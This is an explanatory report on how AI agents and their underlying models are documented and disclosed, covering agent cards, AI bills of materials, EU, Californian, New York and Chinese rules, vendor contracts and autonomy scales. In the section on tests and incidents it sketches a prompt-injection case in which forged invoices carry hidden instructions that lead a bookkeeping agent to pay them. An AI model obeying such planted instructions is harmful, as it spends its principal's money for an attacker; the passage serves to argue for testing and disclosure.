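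SPDX records ancestry as a relationship between two entries, here that B is a descendant of A. It has a similar relationship for a model's training data. Its AI profile also includes a field for whether a system can act without human involvement, so the zero Dutta and Moharir gave AI bills of materials for autonomy seems a little harsh. Model D is harder to record in either format, because B contains no part of D. C could list D's generated text as a dataset and name D as its source.

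Official guidance on what these lists should contain changed twice in 2026. On 29 July, CISA and agencies from more than a dozen countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which applies to all software. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) explains that the new version adds licences, a digital signature and the stage of development at which someone made the list, among other things. The CISA document adds no fields specific to AI and refers readers to the G7's May guidance for those.

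The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (2026) sorts its voluntary minimum elements into seven clusters: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and key performance indicators. For each model, the guidance lists 13 elements, including a name, version, producer, licence and description. It also lists a hash, which is a short code computed from the model's file. Changing the file changes the code, so two companies can compare codes to check that they have exactly the same model.

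The model's description should cover its capabilities, known limitations and lineage. The G7's example of lineage includes earlier models that the developer used "for distillation or finetuning". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, so a full description of B would name both A and D. Such a description would go further than the AI Agent Index, whose cards stop at B, and would record the link to D that Chan and colleagues' ID scheme leaves out.

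However, a description is less useful to software than a dedicated field. The guidance has a more structured element for dependencies, which records that one component includes another or is "largely derived" from it. B is clearly derived from A in this sense. But D supplied only part of B's training data, so two honest vendors might disagree about whether B is largely derived from D.

None of the 13 elements for models is specifically for dangerous-capability tests or past incidents. A vendor could mention some test results under known limitations, or link to them under external references. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide to the elements by the software company Redwerk, says the security cluster covers controls, compliance, policy and references to vulnerabilities. A reference to a known vulnerability would help the bank, but it would not record that C's agent once paid a forged invoice.

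This kind of list isn't especially short either. Even without the performance indicators, the G7's clusters contain 48 elements, more than the 45 fields in the second AI Agent Index, and C would have to repeat the 13 model elements for each model it described in full. Some elements may also be hard to fill in consistently. Allan Friedman, who used to lead CISA's work on SBOMs, liked many of the clusters but said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that many were "hard to measure" or to define in the same way across organisations.

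The main advantage of a component list is that software can compare it with published security alerts. If somebody reports a flaw in A next month, the bank can search for every agent whose list includes A, without asking each vendor or judging how serious a test result is. The July guidance encourages this use, but Help Net Security reports that it treats full verification of a list's accuracy as beyond the minimum elements. The new signature has the same limits as a signature on an A2A agent card.

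### "Know What Is Running"

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China have since taken up the idea for a different reason. On 20 November 2026 they published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, after spending seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They found that these models were already widely used but that much of this use was hard to track. In their foreword the chairmen compare the models with Huawei telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks. They argue that a model is harder to trace than such equipment because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

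The report, which is not binding by itself, puts one set of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists two that serve this aim among the report's 12 recommendations: an AI bill of materials and a standard for where companies source their models. The committees also want Chinese models to be evaluated systematically and kept out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

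The committees want the component list mainly so that buyers can exclude models by origin, whereas the cybersecurity agencies want it so that companies can find components with known flaws. The same entry for model A could serve both purposes, but a published flaw is a finding about the model, while its country of origin is at most a reason for suspicion. The committees argue that origin matters because the behaviour and security of these models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If they are right, the bank would have a reason to look harder at A even if its test results were good, but it would still have no finding that anything was wrong with the model.

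Other proposals in Washington would require even less information. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, in the hope of discouraging the practice. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models. Either measure would need a rule for how ancestry determines whether a model counts as Chinese. It isn't obvious whether a model like B should count if A were Chinese and D American, or the other way round.

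### Two short cards for the bookkeeping agent

C's A2A agent card might look like this, with invented details and the optional icon, documentation and login fields left out:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Ledger Assistant |
| Description | Matches invoices to orders, keeps the ledger and pays suppliers |
| Version | 3.2 |
| Interface | An address on C's domain, the JSON-RPC message format, A2A version 1.0 |
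| Capabilities | Extended card for clients that log in |
| Default input and output | PDF or plain text in, JSON out |
| Skills | Match an invoice; record a transaction; pay a supplier (each with an identifier, description and tags) |
| Provider | Company C |
| Signature | Made with C's key |

A short component list for the same agent might have these entries:

| Component | Producer | Version | Relationship |
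|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger Assistant | Company C | 3.2 | The finished product |
| Scaffold | Company C | 3.2 | Included in Ledger Assistant |
| PDF reader | An open-source project | 5.1 | Included in the scaffold |
| Model B | B's developer | 1.4, with a hash | Included in Ledger Assistant |
| Model A | A's developer | 2.0, with a hash | B is largely derived from it |
| Model D | D's developer | Unknown | B's training data included its outputs |

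The next table shows how far these two documents, and a permissions record in the style of AgentRiskBOM, would answer the bank's eight questions.

| The bank's question | A2A agent card | Permissions record | Component list |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the agent go without approval? | No | Yes | No |
| What else can it do if someone hijacks it? | Advertised skills only | Partly: its tools and access, but not the model's abilities | No |
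| Has it, or a related product, caused losses or given way to an attacker? | No | No | No, but it gives the names to search for |
| Has anyone tested it, and in what form? | No | No | At most a note or link |
| Which models does it descend from? | No | Names B and links to a component list | Yes, if B's developer disclosed them |
| Will the bank hear if C replaces B? | Only if C changes the version and the bank checks | Only if C issues a new record | Only if C issues a new list |
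| Who supplied each answer, and can the bank check it? | A signature identifies the signer | The same | The same, and a hash can identify a model's file |
| Which answers would come only in confidence? | Partly: C can put some in the extended card | No | No |

The permissions record and the component list complement each other well, since each fully covers a question that the other can't. The A2A agent card adds little for the bank because its designers meant it for callers.

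### The reply from those who want tests and incidents

None of the three documents would answer the bank's questions about past losses and tests. People who want a fuller card can argue that those answers distinguish a good agent from a bad one with the same permissions.

Suppose two vendors each offer a bookkeeping agent that can pay up to $2,000 without approval, with the same tools and the same logs. An attacker sends each agent 1,000 forged invoices for $2,000 with hidden instructions to pay. One agent pays a single invoice and loses $2,000, while the other pays 50 and loses $100,000. Their A2A agent cards and permissions records could be identical before the attack. Permissions limit the loss from each failure, but the bank also needs tests or a history of incidents to estimate how often failures happen.

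A component list has a related weakness, because the benefits that the cybersecurity agencies expect from it depend on somebody else producing and publishing findings about the components. If nobody has tested A, or if the companies that had trouble with it kept quiet, the bank can find every agent that descends from A and still have no reason to act.

Some who favour a leaner record seem to accept this. The interviewees in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted a risk assessment on the card, and the paper suggests running evaluations continually and adding the results automatically. The House committees asked for systematic evaluation alongside the bill of materials. Dutta and Moharir say their record is not a safety certificate and doesn't replace monitoring.

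The case for a leaner card is therefore mostly practical. In the second AI Agent Index, most of the safety entries were empty, but few of the others were. A vendor can describe its interfaces and permissions from its own configuration files in an afternoon, whereas a proper test of the finished agent takes money and expertise. If the bank insisted on test results from the start, it might get only a few from C, or lose C as a customer, and it wouldn't learn about the agent's permissions any sooner.

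One compromise is to keep the card short and link it to test reports and incident records that other organisations hold. A2A allows this through its documentation link or an extension, the G7's model cluster through its external references, and AgentRiskBOM through its links to other records. A linked report may still be irrelevant, because it might cover model A alone or a version of B that C no longer uses. The bank's software could at least check that the version and hash in the report match those in C's component list, and reject the report if they don't.

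## The case for telling regulators and builders more than the public

A link from C's card to a test report helps the bank only if the bank can open the report, but some people think much of this material should stay confidential. Credo AI, in a comment that NTIA cites, asked for disclosures to the companies that build on a model and to the responsible government body, but "not the general public". NTIA itself thought the public should see some facts, while sensitive ones might go only to trusted groups, including government, with suitable safeguards.

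Under this kind of graded access, C would have several versions of its card. Anyone could see the agent's name and purpose. The bank might see failure rates after promising not to pass them on, and a regulator could also see the forged invoices that C's testers used.

### Four arguments for confidentiality

The most familiar argument is that public disclosure can reveal trade secrets. *AI Transparency Atlas*, which reviewed public documentation for 50 models, points out that details of training methods, data sources or architecture can expose a developer's competitive advantage (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025). A model's ancestry can be sensitive too. If C's rivals learn that its agent runs on B, they can license B themselves, and C loses whatever advantage it gained by finding a cheap model that is good with invoices.

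However, most of the four facts in the 2024 proposal would reveal little that a competitor could use. A failure rate doesn't show a competitor how to build anything, and any customer can see roughly how much the agent does on its own. Developers would give up more by naming B and A. They may also call something a trade secret when it is merely awkward to disclose. For example, if D's terms of sale forbid customers to train other models on its outputs, B's developer has a reason to hide D that has nothing to do with protecting an invention. Making developers say what kind of fact they have left out, and why, would partly address this.

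Detailed results could also help attackers. A full report on a dangerous-capability test might contain the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, or show which of several models gives the most useful help with an attack. California's legislature accepted a version of this argument in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), its law on the most powerful models. The law keeps companies' reports of safety incidents and their assessments of risks from internal use out of public records, on the ground that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

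This is a strong argument for withholding methods but a weaker one for withholding results. If C reports that its agent paid 50 of 1,000 forged invoices, the bank has most of what it needs without seeing how the invoices were worded. The figure might help criminals choose a target, but they can buy C's agent and try their own invoices on it fairly cheaply, whereas the bank would have to do the same for every vendor that wants access. For payment fraud, publishing results probably helps defenders more than criminals. The balance may be different for biological weapons, because attempts take substantial resources and knowing which model is worth the trouble could be valuable.

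Small developers complain about the cost of documentation. Mamirov and colleagues note that full documentation takes dedicated teams for safety tests, data records and versions. In their scoring, several large developers reached about 80% completeness, while smaller ones ranged from 40% to 65%. These scores are only a rough guide to who struggles, because three language models assigned them by majority vote and a complete document can still be wrong. Legislators have taken the complaint seriously. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models, and the law's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies.

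Confidentiality does little to reduce this cost, though. C has to pay for a test whether one person reads the result or a million do. Graded access could even cost C more. If 20 banks each send their own questionnaire and confidentiality agreement, C's staff have to handle 20 sets of paperwork instead of one web page. A shorter list of questions, or an exemption, would help small developers more, but it would make the card less informative.

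The argument from candour is that a developer that must publish every bad result may run fewer tests or choose easy ones, so some of the information would never exist. C's engineers might tell a regulator that they don't understand why the agent paid those 50 invoices, but they would be less likely to write it on a page that competitors' sales staff can quote.

Confidentiality protects careless reports as well as frank ones. If only one overworked official reads C's report, nobody else can notice that the test was too easy. Mamirov and colleagues argue that documentation improves when people can credibly evaluate it, and that users and regulators mostly lack the means to do so. The law can also protect candour without secrecy. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were made in good faith and were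 reasonable at the time.

The dispute would be easier to settle with a good set of cases in which outsiders used published results to find a fault that a confidential reviewer had missed. *AI Transparency Atlas* provides weaker evidence. Its software searched public documents for all 50 models for less than $3 in total, and found the largest gaps in what developers disclosed about deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. Outsiders can make such cheap comparisons only when documents are public. But the study found missing disclosures rather than faults in the models, and it had no confidential review to compare its findings with.

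Publication also doesn't guarantee that ordinary people will benefit. NTIA quotes researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who think long model cards and system cards are very important but "not serving the needs of users or affected people". That seems a reason to add a short public summary rather than withhold the long version, since journalists, researchers and insurers can read it on other people's behalf. NTIA mentions two US government databases that work roughly like this, one for companies' financial filings and one for harmful reactions to medicines.

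On the whole, these arguments justify keeping attack methods and training recipes from the public. They are much weaker reasons for hiding summary results or model names. They also don't cover the bank, which is neither a regulator nor a builder. If only those two groups have privileged access, the bank gets the same limited card as everyone else.

### What the EU AI Act gives each reader

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example of graded access. It places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. As a rough criterion, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeded 10²³. The Act calls a company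 that builds a product on the model a "downstream provider", shortened here to "builder". The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the model providers.

*Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, divides the readers into three groups:

- The AI Office and national authorities can request technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model and "the results of its evaluation".
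- Builders must receive enough information to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.
- The public gets a summary of the content that the provider used for training.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into a form, the *Model Documentation Form*. Providers don't have to sign the code, but signing is the most straightforward way to show that they comply. Crosses in each row of the form show who may receive the answer. Builders get their items without asking, while the authorities have to request theirs, state a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what they strictly need. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the answers.

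The form isn't especially burdensome to write, since the recommended lengths of its answers add up to about 3,000 words. These are the rows closest to the four facts on an agent card:

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models from which the developer made this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained its data, including any models that generated it | Yes | Yes | No |
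| Proof of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kinds of AI system that may, or may not, include the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters, a measure of the model's size | Precise figure | Range | Range |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

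The form covers dependencies best. If B's developer filled it in, the developer would have to tell C that B is a fine-tune of A, and give A's version if there is more than one. But the dependencies row covers only general-purpose models already on the market, so the developer need not list a base model that a company kept to itself. Model D would also be missing, because B is not a modified copy of it. D belongs in the row on how the developer obtained its data, which goes only to the authorities. C would see a ticked box for synthetic data (data generated by a model) but would not learn which model generated it.

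The row on ancestry also goes beyond the minimum that the Act explicitly requires providers to tell builders. *Annex XII* lists that minimum, which includes the model's tasks, licence, architecture and data sources, but not its base model. A provider that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that it needn't name the base model.

Nobody gets a rating of the model's agency or generality, but the form covers the kinds of AI system that may include the model, with "autonomous systems" as one example. C could learn from this whether B's developer approves of using B in agents, but not how B behaves in one. A list of intended uses also gives only a rough idea of a model's breadth.

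The form has no row for test results. Authorities can request them under Article 53, but a builder has to ask less directly. Under the code, C could ask for additional information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A provider that has signed the code would normally have to reply within 14 days, though it could still refuse to hand over trade secrets.

The Act requires more testing for models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. A separate chapter of the code covers the additional documentation. Even for these models, the Act doesn't list test results among the things builders must receive.

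The bank has fewer rights to information than C because it isn't building on B. It has no right to the builders' items and would have only the public summary of training content. C might not be free to pass on what it knows either, because anyone who receives information from the form must respect its confidentiality, particularly where it includes trade secrets. If B's developer treats B's descent from A as confidential, C may need permission before it puts A on the card.

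### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

All this assumes that B's developer counts as the provider of a general-purpose model, which it may not. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) say that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

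For example, suppose A's developer used 6 × 10²³ operations to train A. B's developer would become a provider if it used more than 2 × 10²³ operations on the fine-tuning. If it used 3 × 10²¹, or 0.5% of A's training compute, it would be far below the threshold.

The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters about the same, so to meet the criterion, B's developer would need to use roughly a third as much data as A's developer did. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

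If the modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For B, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²², a sixth of the threshold based on A's true figure. A base-model developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to count as providers. The documentation form adds to the problem because training compute goes to the authorities but not to builders.

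A modifier that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes, including any new sources of training data. This is sensible, since the modifier can hardly describe the original model's training at first hand, but a reader needs both sets of documents to understand the result. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties that follow, which are much heavier.

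The compute threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training rather than its effect on the model. A short fine-tune that makes a model less likely to refuse improper payments would matter more to the bank than a very long one on Norwegian literature. The Commission's underlying test, whether the model has changed significantly, is closer to what the bank cares about but would be harder to apply.

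Article 53 also exempts developers from the documentation duties to authorities and builders for models that are released under a free and open-source licence, have public weights, architecture and usage information, and don't have systemic risk. The usage information should at least include the model's capabilities and limitations. The Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires large users to get a separate licence. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

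In the bookkeeping example, quite possibly nobody has to give C a record of B's ancestry. A's developer qualifies for the open-source exemption, and B's developer used too little compute to become a provider. D's developer has duties to companies that build on D, but C is building on B. C may itself be the provider of an AI *system*, with separate duties under the Act that depend on the system's use, but it is not the provider of the model. All of these companies could therefore comply with the Act without anyone answering the bank's question about ancestry.

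The duties that do apply took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. A fine can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask a provider to make changes or recall the model. Builders can complain to the AI Office about a provider that breaks the rules.

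The European Commission's *General FAQ* contains two qualifications. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines, including the one-third criterion, are not legally binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### California, New York and China

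California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of certain tests but doesn't require anyone to disclose a base model, whereas the EU form discloses the base model to builders but includes no test results.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. It applies to frontier developers, those that have used or intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

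A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these in an ordinary system card. This is the clearest public duty to report test results in any of these laws, and the bank could read the summaries without anyone's permission.

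SB 53's requirements might not help much with smaller losses caused by agents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The last two relate to agency, but an agent that loses $100,000 on forged invoices is far below the threshold, and a developer could comply fully without testing for that failure.

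SB 53 also gives the state more information than the public. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and the public can't obtain these summaries. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Describing the redactions partly solves a problem that NTIA raised, that outsiders can't tell whether a missing fact was withheld or is unknown.

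Only California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report but don't face this penalty if they fail to publish it.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

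The amended text from the New York State Legislature has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, requires the same public reports, and allows the same redactions. Its confidential summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a statement with that office every two years, or sooner if the details change, listing their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office can require more information, but the law's list does not include a model's abilities or ancestry. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

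China has a narrower rule that is closer to what the bank wants. An application built on a registered model must display the model's name and filing number. Unlike the EU's documentation duties and the two American laws, this rule applies to the company that built the application. If C sold its agent in China and B were registered there, C would have to display B's name and number. A number is harder to confuse than a name such as "GPT". But the rule wouldn't require C to mention A or D, or to report any test.

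The table shows who must be told each fact under these rules. The EU column assumes that the provider has signed the code and doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption.

| Fact | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | China's display rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of agency | Nobody gets a rating; builders, and authorities on request, learn which kinds of system may use the model | Nobody gets a rating; the public may learn something from large developers' risk summaries | As in California | Nobody |
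| Generality | Nobody gets a rating; builders, and authorities on request, learn the intended uses | Nobody gets a rating; the public learns the intended uses | As in California | Nobody |
| Test results | Authorities, on request; builders only if they ask and need them to understand the model | The public, in summary, for catastrophic risks and large developers only; a state office, in confidence, for risks from internal use | As in California | Nobody |
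| Dependencies | Builders, and authorities on request, for models that the developer modified; authorities only, for models that generated training data | Nobody | Nobody | The public, for the registered model only |

C would have no publication duties under either American law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. California's law likewise defines a frontier developer by the training compute that a company has itself used or intends to use. B's developer would therefore fall outside both laws too, even if A were a frontier model. A was trained with 6 × 10²³ operations, which is less than a hundredth of the training-compute threshold in either law.

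### What contracts can do

Where the law gives C and the bank no right to an answer, they can still try to get one by contract. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes how companies negotiate with vendors whose agents run on a model the vendors don't own. These vendors often say that they buy access on standard terms, can't see how the developer trained the model, and learn of changes when everyone else does. They are reluctant to give customers assurances that they haven't received from the developer.

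The article compares this with the early days of cloud computing. Buyers of outsourced services were used to getting a list of important subcontractors, advance notice of changes and sometimes a right to refuse them. Vendors that relied on a cloud company argued that a cloud failure was more like a power cut than a subcontractor's mistake. The two sides eventually shared the responsibility, and vendors covered their part through backup systems, insurance or higher prices. Until they settled this, many buyers moved only their less critical work to the cloud.

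The article acknowledges a limit to this comparison. When a cloud service fails, the product usually stops working and everyone notices. When a developer retunes a model, C's agent keeps running but may make different decisions about which invoices to pay. A promise of 99.9% availability doesn't cover such changes.

Vendors can more reasonably promise things they control. A contract can list the systems an agent may access, the transactions it may complete and the points where a person must approve. If the model changes, the contract can require the vendor to give prompt notice, explain the likely effect and test the replacement. The customer can reduce the agent's authority or suspend the affected function until it approves the new model. If the replacement fails the agreed tests, the customer may be entitled to a refund or help moving to another supplier.

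Some buyers also seek rights directly from the model's developer, such as access for an auditor, which could get them information the vendor doesn't have. But this takes bargaining power, and a small business that buys bookkeeping software is unlikely to persuade D's developer to negotiate. Even C may not manage it. If A's developer publishes A's weights under a standard open licence, it may have no other contract with B's developer in which to promise test results or a warning about faults.

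Although the bank isn't C's customer for the agent, it can attach similar terms to the use of its payment service. It could require C to name the exact version of B, supply any tests of the finished agent, and give notice before replacing the model. It could limit the agent to small payments at first and raise the limit after a few months without trouble. If many banks asked for the same terms, C could prepare one set of answers for all of them.

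These terms would apply only to the parties that sign them. Another bank would have to negotiate its own, and an investigator might not see the answers until after a loss. The terms also can't make C disclose facts it doesn't have. C can promise to tell the bank before replacing B, because C makes that decision, but it can't name D if B's developer never disclosed D. In that case C should enter "unknown" on the card, and the bank can keep the payment limit low until C finds out.

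## Can degree of agency and generality be measured well enough to record?

A developer can't disclose an agent's degree of agency or its generality until somebody chooses a scale and applies it, whereas B's developer already knows which models went into B, even if it won't tell C. Chan and colleagues ask for "evaluations" of both agency and generality on the card. For agency they cite benchmarks such as AgentBench and GAIA, which test whether an agent can complete set tasks. But a company can take a model that does well on such tests and build an agent that asks its user before every step, so a benchmark score alone can't establish the agent's degree of agency.

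### Scales for agency and autonomy

The definition of agency in the 2024 proposal condenses a longer account by Chan, Salganik and colleagues in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). It has four axes:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
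- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its developers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions build on one another to reach a goal, or its predictions extend into the future.

The paper gives the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks out the papers and writes up the results, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Similarly, C's agent has more agency if a customer can tell it to keep the books up to date than if the customer has to say which invoice belongs to which order.

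These four axes have no levels. They can rank two systems if one is ahead on all four, but they can't rank an agent that plans a month of payments and waits for approval against one that pays immediately and considers only the current invoice. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, which they see as closest to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues consider them autonomous but without agency.

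Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do provide levels, from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. They adapted their autonomy levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving. At level 0 the system can act only as its principal (the person or system in charge of it) dictates. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight at all. Efficacy combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it acts in. Goal complexity rises from a single goal with a direct route to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order, and at the top to goals that it generates itself. The fourth dimension is generality. The paper rates four systems, all fairly old by now:

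| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

An agent's whole row is much more informative than any one number in it. For example, AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy level, even though a mistake by Claude could delete somebody's files and a mistake by AlphaGo loses a game.

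Payments fit the efficacy scale badly. The scale distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones, where the agent affects the world only through people, and physical ones, where it acts on tangible objects. When C's agent pays a supplier, no person carries out the payment and no object moves. An agent with intermediate impact gets level 3 in a mediated environment and level 4 in a physical one, so two careful raters could give C's agent different levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scheme as initial guidance that needs refinement.

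A simpler scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It covers only autonomy, meaning how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs unattended all day. Each of the five levels corresponds to a role for the user:

| Level | User's role | What C's agent might do |
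|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests a match when the bookkeeper asks for one; she plans and does the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the bookkeeper, who can edit its entries or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks her about unclear invoices; she can comment but may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts her only when something blocks it or an important action needs her approval |
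| 5 | Observer | Does everything, including payments; she can read the log or shut it down |

The model can be the same at every level. Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same tools and research request, at all five levels. At level 2 the user edits the agent's plan directly, while at level 4 the agent displays the plan and carries it out. C could therefore move its agent up or down the scale by changing its approval settings, without changing B.

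For the bank, the step from level 4 to level 5 matters most, because at level 5 a person no longer approves payments. But this step may add less risk than it seems to. Feng and colleagues worry that a bored user will approve everything, and note that an agent that needs only one easy approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting the agents that companies build for their own use, traces scales like this back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It uses Feng's five levels for its own ratings. However, there is no common standard, and some labels clash. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the scales, lists one where level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI helps when a person calls on it. In Feng's scale, the *user* is the consultant,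 at level 3. "Collaborator" is level 3 in the first scale and level 2 in Feng's. The bank couldn't interpret an entry such as "autonomy: 3" unless C also named the scale.

### How the AI Agent Index applied the scales

Staufer and colleagues drew on all three frameworks when they chose agents for the second AI Agent Index. They turned the more abstract properties into checks, using the minimum of three tool calls for goal complexity and write access to a computer with a choice of tools for interaction with the environment.

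These checks have the advantage that different people could apply them and get much the same results, but they only test whether an agent meets a minimum. C's agent would make three tool calls by opening an invoice, finding the order and updating the ledger, and the check wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that makes 3,000.

Autonomy levels are hard to convert from one scale to another. Staufer and colleagues required level 3 autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and treated it as equivalent to level 2 (collaborator) on Feng's. But a system that does most tasks alone and needs input only for critical decisions seems at least as close to Feng's level 3 or 4.

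The Index's ratings on Feng's scale are mostly ranges. Within one chat product, ordinary conversation was at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4. The five browser agents were at levels 4 to 5, and two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to be involved once a task had started. On business platforms, a customer building an agent works with the software at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent is started by an event such as a new email and often runs at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but the customer can turn that off.

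C's product resembles Breeze in this respect, so its level depends partly on a setting each customer controls. A level for a whole category can also hide whether an agent stops for approval at high-risk steps, which is what matters to the bank. Four agents in the Index work largely alone in a browser but stop for approval at steps such as logins and payments.

Like the rest of the Index, these levels come from public information, not from tests of how the agents behaved. For agent-building platforms, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. Their ratings therefore describe what a product allows, which may differ from how most customers use it.

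### Reading the scaffold's code

C could rate its agent without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- what actions the agents can take, from conversation only to running any code they write
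- how far the environment confines them
- whether the developer fixed the order in which the agents interact
- whether the agents consult a person always, only at the end, or never
- how well people can monitor what the agents do

Parts of this are simple to look up. AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for running without human input.

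Three researchers rated every application. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on the order of interactions (0.67) and on human input (0.65), but less well on monitoring (0.47) and poorly on actions (0.30). The low agreement on actions is a problem for the bank, which cares a great deal about what an agent can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the code harder to assess.

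The human-input setting can also mislead, because in some applications one agent consults the user while several others work in the background without consulting anyone. The paper leaves open whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click.

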